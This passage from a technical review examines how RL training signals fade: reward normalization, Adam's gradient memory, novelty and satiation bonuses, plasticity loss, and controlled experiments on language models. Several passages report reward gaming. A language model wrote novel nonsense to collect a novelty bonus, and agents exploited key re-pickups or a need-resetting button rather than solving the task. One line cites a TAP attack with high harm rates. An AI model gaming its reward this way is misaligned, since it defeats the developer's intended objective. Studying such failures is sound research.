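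Their method, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then rescales them across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, meeting both goals gives ±1.41 instead of ±0.71. Liu and colleagues also mention a group of three in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal. With equal weights, GDPO doesn't provide one either, because the two sets of normalized advantages cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case that GDPO can handle.

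A reward can also lose most of its effect when another reward varies much more. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards share a divisor, each one's effective weight is its assigned weight times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Suppose four of 16 replies lose 0.5 for opening with "Okay", which gives the penalty a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 4 and are unrelated to how the replies open, the penalty's effective weight is 0.05, while the scores' is almost 1. If the scores' standard deviation falls to 0.2, the penalty's effective weight rises to 0.73, slightly more than the scores'.

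Separate normalization gives both a weight of 1 in each case. A penalty of 50 then has the same effect as one of 0.5, so a developer who wants a stronger penalty has to increase the weight applied after normalization. The normalized penalty for each violation also grows as violations become rarer, from −1 when half of the 16 replies contain a violation to −3.9 when only one does.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which occurs when rewards oppose each other. If a reward model adds 0.5 for "Okay" and a penalty subtracts 0.5, the two cancel in the total. The shared divisor then shrinks to the size of the remaining random variation, and dividing by it magnifies that noise.

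GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the comparisons that Liu and colleagues ran. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, 80.7% of its answers had the right format after GDPO, compared with 76.3% after GRPO. When they kept GRPO but removed the division, the model never learned the format. This is hard to reconcile with the diagnostic run that improved without division, and the effect may depend on the mix of rewards.

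Even with GDPO, changing a reward's weight did not always change behavior much. In mathematics training with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On one set of competition problems, the share of overlong answers changed by at most about one percentage point. They attribute this to the length goal being much easier to meet than the correctness goal. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight lengthened answers more predictably. So if behavior barely responds to a change in a penalty's weight, the goal may be easy to meet.

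Girgis and colleagues studied penalties whose weights rise automatically while violations exceed a target. They trained a model to plan driving routes and compared normalization using a shared divisor with normalization using separate ones. With the shared divisor, the penalty weight for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the model still missed the target. Separate divisors raised the overall driving score from 0.743 to 0.774 in ordinary scenarios and from 0.436 to 0.516 in harder ones, though the researchers acknowledge that they don't exactly preserve the original objective. On SafeTask, an automatically rising penalty did little to reduce harm, with *TAP* reporting harm rates of 97% to 99%.

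### Adam's memory of past gradients

The Adam optimizer rescales each change in the weights by a memory of earlier gradients. For each weight in the network, it keeps two running averages of the gradient g:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

step = learning rate × m / √v

The formulas use the usual decay rates and omit a correction for the start of training and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Past gradients lose half their weight in m after about seven updates and in v after about 700. If the gradient g stays constant, m settles at g and √v at the size of g, so the step size equals the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small.

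When a gradient suddenly grows, m adjusts much faster than v, and the steps become too large. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson et al., 2024) derives the size of this overshoot. After a very large jump in the gradient, the first step is √10 (about 3.2) times the normal size. The steps then grow further before slowly returning to normal.

Suppose a penalty produces a constant gradient for a long time, stops, and then returns at its old strength. While the penalty is absent, v decays, so the returning gradient is divided by a smaller number. We can use the same update rules to calculate the largest step after a gap of any length.

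| Updates without the penalty | Largest step after it returns, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.05 |
| 500 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 5.4 |

When the penalty returns after 5,000 updates without it, the steps peak at the 17th update, then fall to 3.1 times their normal size by the 100th and 1.3 times by the 1,000th. Over the first 100 updates, the weight moves about four times as far as it would have if the penalty had never stopped.

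This mechanism comes closest to habituation of those in this section. The average v works much like the leaky memory in Smart and colleagues' model. The response to an identical gradient declines because the gradient has been repeated, and it recovers on its own during a pause, with more recovery after a longer pause. However, the steps grow for the first 17 updates, so the decline meets the formal definition of habituation only if each pulse is a block of updates, say 50.

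Some other hallmarks fit less well. Weak stimuli usually habituate faster than strong ones, but Adam's steps follow the same curve for a constant gradient of any size. In dishabituation, a strong unrelated stimulus restores the response, but in Adam a strong unrelated gradient on the same weight raises v further and makes the next response to the penalty smaller. Stimulus specificity is only partial. Adam keeps a separate v for each weight, so a new penalty would have its full effect on different weights but would share the old penalty's divisor on the same weights.

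In practice the effect is probably much smaller than the example suggests, because other rewards and random sampling keep contributing to v while the penalty is absent. If this background is typically as large as the penalty's own gradient, the response when the penalty returns is at most about 1.4 times normal, even after a very long absence. If the background is ten times as large as the penalty's gradient, the response is about 0.5% above normal.

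Ellis and colleagues measured gradients while an agent learned a survival game with PPO. Each new batch of experience increased the overall gradient by only about 29%. The steps overshot, but they fell back faster than the theory predicted because the gradient soon shrank. Limiting the size of the gradient and using a larger value for the constant that prevents division by zero, both common safeguards, also dampen the effect.

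Many developers of language models also set Adam's decay rate for v to 0.95 instead of 0.999. A past gradient's contribution to v then halves in about 14 updates, and the overshoot never exceeds 10%, even for a gradient that arrives alone after an arbitrarily long absence. Many training runs are also too short for a penalty to disappear for thousands of updates and return.

Fully resetting Adam's memory removes both the overshoot and the decline, because bias correction then keeps a constant gradient's steps at their normal size from the first update. It is less clear whether resets improve learning. In experiments with game-playing agents, *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) found that clearing v alone helped considerably, while clearing m alone did not. Ellis and colleagues tuned each method separately on different games and found that full resets made agents worse. Resetting only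 the count of updates, which Adam uses for bias correction, raised their agents' score from 29% to 66% of human level.

Adam's running averages of past gradients and their squares are part of the optimizer, not the policy, so they don't affect a finished model. They could still distort a probe test. If the early copy of the model started with fresh averages and the late copy kept averages built up over thousands of penalties, their update steps could differ even if the two networks were equally easy to change. The experimenter should reset the averages for both copies and apply the penalty at the same strength after any normalization. If the late copy still responded less to the penalty, its weaker response would need another explanation.

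## Rewards that are designed to fade

Developers sometimes want a reward to wear off. An agent searching a maze for a single prize may wander for thousands of steps without any reward, so it has no reason to prefer one path to another. A novelty bonus solves this by rewarding the agent for reaching places it has rarely visited. For a language model, the bonus goes to answers unlike those it usually writes. The bonus should shrink as a place or an answer becomes familiar, or the agent may keep collecting it instead of looking for the prize.

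The decline in a novelty bonus happens in the reward function, not in the policy. A bonus of 0.1 can change the policy as much late in training as early on, but visits to familiar places no longer earn that much. To compare a novelty bonus with the hallmarks of habituation, we can treat each visit as the stimulus and the bonus it earns as the response.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus for the Nth visit to a place is 1/√N, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the 100th and 0.01 on the 10,000th. The square root comes from statistics, where the typical error in an average of N noisy measurements shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus reflects how much the agent may still have to learn about a place. The bonus never reaches zero, and its total keeps growing, to about 19 after 100 visits and 199 after 10,000.

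This bonus declines with repetition, and the decline is specific to the stimulus, since the first visit to a new place still earns a bonus of 1. But the bonus never recovers, because a visit count can't fall. The 101st visit earns the same bonus whether it comes one step or a million steps after the 100th.

Some designs count visits only within an episode, which is one attempt at the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) used such a bonus as a control. The bonus was proportional to 1/√N for the Nth time an agent saw a particular view in an episode. The full bonus returns when the next episode starts, but not after a long absence within an episode. This is elicited recovery, because it depends on the reset.

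Language models rarely write exactly the same long answer twice, so developers have to decide which answers to count as the same. *CDE* (Dai, Song et al., 2025) converted the model's internal representation of each answer into a short code and counted how often each code appeared. Most answers got the same code or a neighboring one, so an answer that took a new approach could get as small a bonus as a familiar one. Under GRPO, a bonus that is nearly equal for every answer in a group also has almost no effect.

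### Bonuses that learn what is familiar

Random network distillation, a method from 2018, replaces the count with two small networks that receive the same description of a state or answer. One has fixed random weights, and the other, the predictor, learns to reproduce its output. The bonus is the predictor's error, which is large for unfamiliar inputs and small for inputs like those it has trained on.

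In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) applied this method to answers to math problems. They averaged the language model's internal activations over the answer's tokens at three layers and trained a separate predictor for each layer. Each predictor took one training step per policy update.

Unlike a count-based bonus, this one can recover. If the model stops writing a certain kind of answer, the predictor trains only on other kinds, and neural networks often become less accurate on data they are no longer trained on. The next answer of that kind may then earn a larger bonus than the last one did. That would be spontaneous recovery, although the rest period has to consist of further training, as in the probe test.

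Punjwani and Goldblum's version of the bonus could also recover as the language model's weights change, because even an identical answer may gradually produce activations that the predictor wasn't trained on. They also restarted both networks with new random weights in every round of training, which restores the bonus all at once.

Dai and colleagues built a different self-fading bonus from PPO's critic, the network that predicts rewards. They gave the critic several output heads and added a bonus where the heads' predictions differed. The predictions converged during training, so the average bonus fell steadily without a schedule. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this bonus becomes proportional to a count-based one. With 16 heads, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, but with two heads it hardly changed.

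### When a bonus ends too early or never ends

Suppose a maze forks near the entrance. An agent explores half of the left branch, using up the bonuses along the way, then happens to enter the right branch and finds new ones. The rest of the left branch still has its full bonuses, but the agent has never collected them and the route to them now gives almost no reward, so it may never go back. Researchers call this problem detachment. Counting visits separately in each episode helps, because the bonuses along the route return at the start of every episode.

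A bonus based on prediction error can also last too long if the agent finds an endless source of surprises. Metoyer recounts an experiment in which researchers gave a curiosity-driven agent a television and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although agents sometimes still learned the task. A count-based bonus has the same weakness if the agent treats every random picture as a new state.

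Language models can produce their own noise. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus for all answers, training became unstable because the model could increase its reward by writing novel nonsense, so they gave it only for correct answers.

Dai and colleagues also rewarded wrong answers in a second method, which gives a larger bonus to answers the model is less likely to produce. The bonus is the average of −ln(probability) over the answer's tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 50%, the bonus is 0.69 before scaling, and at 90% it is 0.11. Training that makes an answer more likely therefore reduces its bonus. To discourage nonsense, the researchers capped the bonus at a third of the size of the correctness reward, so it could not turn a penalty into a reward.

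They also multiplied this bonus by a weight that could change during training, and compared four schedules for the weight. Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 300 steps.

| Weight on the bonus | Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Problems from a 2024 competition solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Constant | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Linear decline | 48.7% | 40.4% |
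| Cosine-shaped decline | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| Abrupt cut | 50.6% | 48.5% |

The constant bonus did not raise average accuracy, and the randomness of the model's answers kept fluctuating. Dai and colleagues think the abrupt cut worked best because it kept exploration strong early on, whereas the gradual schedules weakened the bonus too soon. This is plausible, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

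Like a learning-rate schedule, this is not habituation, because the weight falls regardless of how often the model has produced a particular answer.

### What remains once the bonus is gone

The model whose bonus was cut abruptly still finished more accurate than the one that never had a bonus, so some of the bonus's effect on accuracy remained after it was removed. The bonus also seems to have affected confidence. Under ordinary GRPO, the model was at first more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference disappeared during training. With the bonus, it lasted throughout.

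After the cut, the model may stop exploring, because nothing rewards it for using several correct methods instead of one. In the Geodesic simulations described earlier, one of two equally rewarded actions could come to dominate by chance.

Punjwani and Goldblum tried to keep the discoveries that come from a novelty bonus without the bonus's side effects. Their method, ExpDis, trains one or more explorer models with the bonus and keeps the shortest usable correct answer to each problem, up to 500 answers per round. A separate student model learns to imitate these answers, then trains with DAPO on correctness alone.

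In the comparison with DAPO, both methods used 300 reinforcement-learning updates, and ExpDis used 200 of its updates on the explorers. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% on five mathematics benchmarks after ordinary DAPO and 45.1% when the bonus was part of its own reward. It averaged 48.9% after one round of ExpDis and 51.8% when the same updates were divided among several rounds and explorers. DAPO reached only 47.3% with four times as many steps. The methods ranked in the same order on two other models.

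Adding the bonus directly also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions to modestly below the original model's. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure other abilities, so it provides no signal for repairing damage to them.

The student kept some of the explorer's variety. For the smallest model, 42% of the four-word sequences in the explorer's answers to a problem were distinct, compared with 36% for its student and 31% after ordinary DAPO. Quadrupling the bonus raised the explorer's share to 55% but lowered the student's to 28%. Over repeated rounds, students came to use almost as wide a range of solution methods as their explorers, but their wording became less varied.

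These figures measure how much novelty passes from one model to another through a few hundred filtered examples, not what a model keeps after its own bonus ends. The abrupt cut tests that more directly. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from novelty and how much from imitating short, correct answers. Training a student on answers from an explorer without a bonus would help separate the two.

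A direct bonus can also raise accuracy. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) stored earlier answers to each problem and gave a correct answer a larger reward if it differed from all of them. Applied at every step, this bonus alone raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 66.4% to 70.6%.

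The disagreement may come partly from how the bonus enters the update. Hu and colleagues add it after GRPO has normalized the rewards, because they found that adding it earlier distorts the effect of the correctness reward. Punjwani and Goldblum include it in the reward itself. However, Hu and colleagues used only mathematical benchmarks, so their bonus might also have damaged other abilities undetected.

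### Rewards relative to expectations

A novelty bonus is an addition to the main reward, which stays fixed. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), studied agents whose main reward depends on what they have come to expect. They trained simulated agents on

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the reward from the task and Q is the agent's current estimate of an action's long-run value. The aspiration level ρ is a standard that the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each part counts.

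The expectation term, r − Q, shrinks with repetition. Suppose an agent trains on this term alone, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and stays on a square where food gives a reward of 1 per step. The term is 1 on the first step, 0.35 on the eleventh and eventually about 0.01. As with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, time away from the square does not restore the term. It recovers only if the agent goes to the square and finds no food, which lowers Q.

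The researchers placed the agents in small grids with food, poison and squares that were hard to leave. They searched for the best settings for each kind of agent, so the results show how well these rewards can work when tuned. The table gives the average task reward that agents collected over their lifetimes on a 7 × 7 grid.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation term only | Aspiration term only | Expectation and aspiration |
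|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The expectation term alone made a large difference only when the food moved. An agent trained on the task reward comes to value the food square at up to 100, the discounted total of the future food it predicts. After the food moves, this estimate falls slowly, so the agent stays where it is. In a small example with both other terms, the estimate settles at about 1 and falls much faster.

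Most of the gain came from the aspiration term, which doesn't fade because it subtracts the same amount at every step. Empty squares that the agent has visited get a negative value, while unvisited ones stay at zero, so the agent moves on to new squares, much as it would with a novelty bonus.

The aspiration term can also cause harm. In a 13 × 13 grid where each meal returned the agent to the start, an agent with only this term began to avoid the food. The value of the starting squares had fallen with every visit, so the agent took long detours to avoid returning there. Adding the expectation term prevented this, because once the agent's estimate for a starting square was negative, a reward of zero was better than expected and stopped the value from falling further. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also solved the problem.

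Dubey and colleagues then gave agents a repeated choice among ten options with random payoffs. When the options were almost equally good, the aspiration term didn't improve the agents' choices but reduced the reward they trained on. When the payoffs drifted constantly, the best strategy was to keep raising the aspiration level. Agents that did so earned about 34,600 on average, compared with 32,200 for agents without the term, even though the reward they trained on fell over time. The researchers compare these agents to people who have more and more but are never satisfied, though they acknowledge that equating an agent's reward with happiness is simplistic.

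They also tested a standard count-based method, upper confidence bound (UCB). It did best when the payoffs were clearly different and stayed fixed, but when they shuffled the payoffs halfway through, the agents with aspirations did better from then on. In the usual version of UCB, an option's bonus is proportional to √(ln t / N), where t is the current step and N is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. If the agent stops choosing an option, its bonus recovers as t grows, but very slowly, rising by about 5% between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

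Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent could use expected prediction errors to choose its own goals. A goal would attract the agent as long as pursuing it was likely to go better than predicted. Once the agent could predict the outcome perfectly, the goal would no longer attract it, and the agent would choose another. Gershman connects this to evidence that people quickly get used to good fortune, but has not yet tested the idea in experiments.

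### Diminishing and satiating rewards

A reward can also fade by a fixed proportion on each visit. *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* (Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues, 2023) multiplies a place's original reward by λⁿ, where n is the number of earlier visits and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a reward of 1 falls to 0.5 and then 0.25, and the total over all visits never exceeds 2. As with a simple count, the reward does not recover between visits.

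Ordinary value learning calculates a place's value from the immediate reward and the value of the next place. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that this calculation fails when the reward depends on earlier visits, because the same place can then be worth different amounts at different times. Their alternative estimates how often the agent will visit each place, giving repeat visits less weight. In a four-room maze where the true λ was 0.5, agents that assumed a higher λ stayed too long at rewarding places, and agents that assumed a lower one left too early.

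Metoyer's satiation reward does recover by itself. The agent has three needs, which are to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows with time up to a maximum of 1 and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The drive D is the sum of the squares of the needs, and the reward at each step is the amount by which D falls:

reward = D_t − D_{t+1}

Picking up a key reduces that need from 0.5 to 0, which gives the agent a reward of about 0.25. Picking it up again immediately gives almost no reward. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, the need is back at 0.5 after 80 steps, and another pickup gives 0.25 again. But the agent has also received penalties totaling 0.25 as the need grew, so the cycle gives no net reward.

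The same cancellation limits the total reward, because the rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, and the final drive can't be negative, so no behavior can earn more than 0.75 from satiation.

This reward helped agents learn to unlock a door and reach a goal. All 20 training runs succeeded with it, compared with 11 of 20 with the task reward alone. The recovery of the needs apparently wasn't the reason, since agents first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 steps when their needs grew back and about 283,000 when they did not. Metoyer concludes that the benefit came mainly from rewarding useful subgoals such as picking up the key.

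To test exploration separately, Metoyer kept only the need for new views and compared satiation with the per-episode count bonus. The count bonus succeeded in 17 of 20 runs. Satiation succeeded in 11 when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew four times as fast.

The satiation reward is not stimulus-specific, so it behaves more like satiety than habituation, which may explain the difference. Each new view reduces the need by 0.1, so if the need hardly grows between views, the agent receives 0.09 for the first, 0.01 for the fifth and nothing for the sixth, even though it has never seen the sixth before. By contrast, the agent receives the full count bonus for every new view.

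Faster recovery also encouraged pointless repetition. Some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, although this lost them reward overall as their other needs grew. Eighteen of 20 runs ended this way when needs grew by 1/30 per step, compared with none of 20 at 1/160. At a growth rate of 1/40, the repetition appeared in 9 of 20 runs when Metoyer normalized the advantages and in none without normalization.

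The limit of 0.75 didn't stop agents from taking a shortcut either. Metoyer gave some agents a button that set all their needs to zero. These agents learned to reach the goal in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the button. They collected over 90% of the maximum satiation reward but missed the larger total, at least 1.46, that they could have earned by pressing the button once or twice and then reaching the goal. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored success in all 20 runs tested.

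## When the network itself becomes harder to change

When a novelty bonus fades, the reward shrinks but the network stays just as easy to train. Long training can also change the network itself so that it learns more slowly from whatever comes next, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare (2023) trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in reinforcement learning. This differs from forgetting because it affects tasks the network has never seen.

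Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the loss by comparison with a new network:

plasticity loss = error of the long-trained network after training on a new task − error of a fresh network after the same training

This comparison is less useful for language models, because a pretrained model usually learns a new text task far faster than a random network. Researchers therefore tend to compare earlier and later copies of the same model.

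Networks usually lose plasticity when what they have to learn changes. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to memorize random labels for pictures and kept replacing some of the labels. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm, but replacing 10% at a time made the networks decline quickly. Reinforcement learning changes its own training data, because each update to the policy changes the next rollouts. A critic also has to predict larger total rewards as the policy improves, and Lyle and colleagues found that large targets reduce plasticity even when they never change. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids at least that cause.

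### Inactive units, growing weights and collapsing features

A network consists of many small units that each turn their inputs into one number. If a unit outputs zero for every input, no gradient passes through it and its incoming weights stop changing. To find such units, researchers divide the average size of a unit's output by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if the result is below a threshold such as 0.01. A unit can also become too simple. One common type outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so if all its inputs become positive, it just copies them.

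The average size of a network's weights also tends to grow during training. Many networks rescale the signals in each layer, so doubling a layer's weights may not change its output. But an update of a given size then changes those weights by only half as large a proportion. Large weights can also make the error surface more sharply curved, so training steps overshoot more easily.

Features are the patterns of activity a network uses to represent its inputs. If they collapse, the network represents different inputs in nearly the same way and has trouble learning different responses to them. Researchers usually measure this collapse by the effective rank, the smallest number of directions that account for, say, 95% of the total strength of the features. If five directions have strengths of 20 each, the effective rank is five, but if their strengths are 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1, it is two.

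Researchers have not settled which of these changes cause the loss and which only accompany it. Klein and colleagues describe an optimizer that greatly reduced curvature but helped game-playing agents less than resetting weights did, even though resetting left curvature higher. Lyle and colleagues think several mechanisms work independently. They recommend combining layer normalization, which rescales signals within the network, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

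### Telling fatigue from habituation

Loss of plasticity is comparable to fatigue because it weakens the effect of every training signal, including penalties the developer has never used before. The developer can distinguish it from habituation by testing the network with a new penalty, much as Lloyd and colleagues distinguished fatigue from habituation in rats by moving the light.

Suppose the experimenter briefly applies the old "Okay" penalty and a new penalty to an early and a late copy of a model, with matched rates for both habits. The table uses invented numbers to show the late copy's shift in log-odds as a share of the early copy's shift.

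| Change in the late copy | Old penalty | New penalty | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Habituation to the old penalty | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Loss of plasticity | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Both | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |

Habituation and loss of plasticity look identical when a model is tested only with the old penalty. Dividing the result for the old penalty by the result for a new one removes the general slowdown in learning and leaves the effect specific to the old penalty.

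Recovery after a rest is a less reliable sign of habituation. Lyle and colleagues point out that a loss of plasticity need not be permanent, since further training can move a network out of a region where learning is slow. A late copy might therefore regain its response to the "Okay" penalty during a rest even if it never habituated. In that case, its response to the new penalty should recover too.

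Klein and colleagues describe another diagnostic, called plasticity injection. The experimenter freezes the later layers of the network and creates two identical sets of new layers, adding the output of one to the network's output and subtracting the output of the other. The two cancel at first, so the network's output doesn't change, but only the set whose output is added can learn. If learning then speeds up a lot, the old layers were slowing it down.

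### Early and late losses in control tasks

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) measured plasticity throughout training. In each test, the network trained on new targets, made by adding random offsets to its current outputs. Its plasticity was the share of the initial error that it removed in a fixed number of steps. The offsets are always about the same size, so early and late networks start with about the same error, much as the probe test starts both copies at the same rate of "Okay".

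They trained agents to move three simulated bodies for a million steps, with varying amounts of noise in the agents' observations or actions. In the two hardest settings, the critics lost plasticity mostly very early in training. Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps improved performance on the two harder tasks, and each reset was followed by a smaller loss of plasticity than the one before. On the easiest task, noise in the observations helped agents stay plastic. In the worst failure, which was of a different kind, the value estimates of ordinary agents on one task grew out of control under heavy noise, and training did not recover.

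Because a network can lose some of its ability to learn early in training, it matters when the experimenter saves the early copy for a probe test. A copy saved after the drop would already learn slowly, so comparing it with a late copy would miss most of the loss.

Networks can also lose plasticity late in training. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) trained agents for 400 million steps on control tasks whose conditions kept changing. With ordinary Adam, the share of dormant units rose steadily, then faster after 200 to 300 million steps, around the time performance fell. The shorter experiments would fit into the first 0.25% of such a run, so the two results are compatible. The experiments also use different measures, and a network can lose plasticity without gaining dormant units.

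### What a reset costs

Resets work because fresh random weights learn easily, but they also erase what the network had learned. An agent that stores its past experience can relearn from it, though it performs badly in the meantime. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids this drop in performance by using two networks. One acts while the other learns from the same experience. At fixed intervals, the method resets the acting network and the other takes over. Averaged over training, this method scored about 38% higher than agents without resets and 12% higher than agents with ordinary resets.

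Milder resets keep more of the network. A soft reset replaces each weight with a mixture, such as 80% of its current value and 20% of a new random one. A targeted reset gives only the least useful units new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so these units don't affect the output until training changes those outgoing weights. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, both targeted resets and a newer method based on partial resets kept the share of dormant units nearly constant. A full reset would erase a language model's pretraining, so it isn't an option there.

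### Does size protect language models?

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting vocabulary embeddings. Training went through eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy. They reset the optimizer before each language so that stored information about earlier gradients could not explain a slowdown.

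All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. The researchers estimate the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, although the larger of these is 22 times the size of any model they tested.

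By comparison, the counseling run described earlier had 200 steps of 512 replies. Even at 500 tokens per reply, that is only about 50 million tokens. Reinforcement learning may affect a network differently from pretraining, but a run of that length seems unlikely to cause this kind of loss by itself.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so changing languages was not essential. None of the usual measurements explained the loss. In the 106-million-parameter model, average weight size fell for 12 cycles while learning got worse. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity without a similar rise in dormant units after the fifth cycle. This uneven damage could complicate the probe test, because a penalty that acts mainly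 through a damaged layer might weaken more than others. Several new penalties would therefore be a better control than one.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues see support for their formula in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). After fine-tuning, a model with 1 billion parameters did up to 3% worse at following instructions when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such effect. However, Springer and colleagues attribute the drop to longer pretraining making the weights more fragile. In small models, random changes of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. A fragile model could respond to a penalty as strongly as ever and still end up worse because it loses other abilities.

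Developers may be able to preserve plasticity during pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay, which is usually set to 0.1. For a billion-parameter model with long pretraining, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining error, but 0.3 gave better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

### Reinforcement learning after too much fine-tuning

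Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes, then trained both versions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The 32-pass version started with a slightly higher average score (10.0 against 9.1) but gained less from GRPO (4.9 points against 7.9). Its weights also changed less, even though its gradients were larger.

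To repair it, the researchers averaged its weights with those of the original model and restored a small set of units to their original values. This lowered the score to 5.4, but GRPO then raised it to 17.5, slightly above the 17.0 that the lightly fine-tuned version reached.

These results may reflect a shortage of varied rollouts more than a network that has become harder to change. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) makes this case with a 3-billion-parameter programming model. As fine-tuning increased from 1 to 5.8 passes, the model's success rate before reinforcement learning rose from 15% to 19%, but its highest chance of solving a problem within ten attempts during GRPO fell from 81% to 48%. The heavily fine-tuned version was also much more certain of its next token, with an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.024, compared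 with 0.184 for the less fine-tuned version.

In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned version's success rate dropped to 2%. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so provide no signal. A second model, which solved 35% to 41% of problems before GRPO, showed no such failure. A supervised probe would help settle whether the network itself had become harder to change, since it supplies the correct answers instead of relying on the model to sample them.

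### Rewards that make later learning faster

Reward training can also raise plasticity. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapts a classic experiment in which pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel, while its partner's panel did nothing. Psychologists call the partner "yoked" because its outcomes depend on another animal's behavior. Later, the dogs with control learned to escape shocks in a new box, but most yoked dogs did not.

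Schulz used two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a simple two-turn game. Over 64 updates of eight games each, the first copy had a 90% chance of a reward after that sequence and a 10% chance after any other. The second, "yoked" copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both received a small penalty for choosing B first, which represented the effort of pressing the panel.

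Each copy then learned a similar game with new answer tokens, in separate runs for four different target sequences. Schulz reset the optimizer and standardized the scale of the trained weights so that neither could give one copy an advantage. Averaged over the first 32 updates, the copies with control gained 4.02 percentage points more in expected reward, net of costs, than their yoked twins, and they were ahead in all eight pairs. Both groups reached about the same level after 16 updates, so the difference was in speed. The advantage was 3.02 points with eight other starting versions of the model and 3.90 points with the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

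To find out whether control helped one copy or the lack of it harmed the other, Schulz compared both with reference copies, which rehearsed a second game like the others but did no reward learning. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. The yoked copies gained 0.56 points more (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 1.50), so random rewards did them little or no harm. The yoked dogs, by contrast, did much worse than dogs that had never received shocks.

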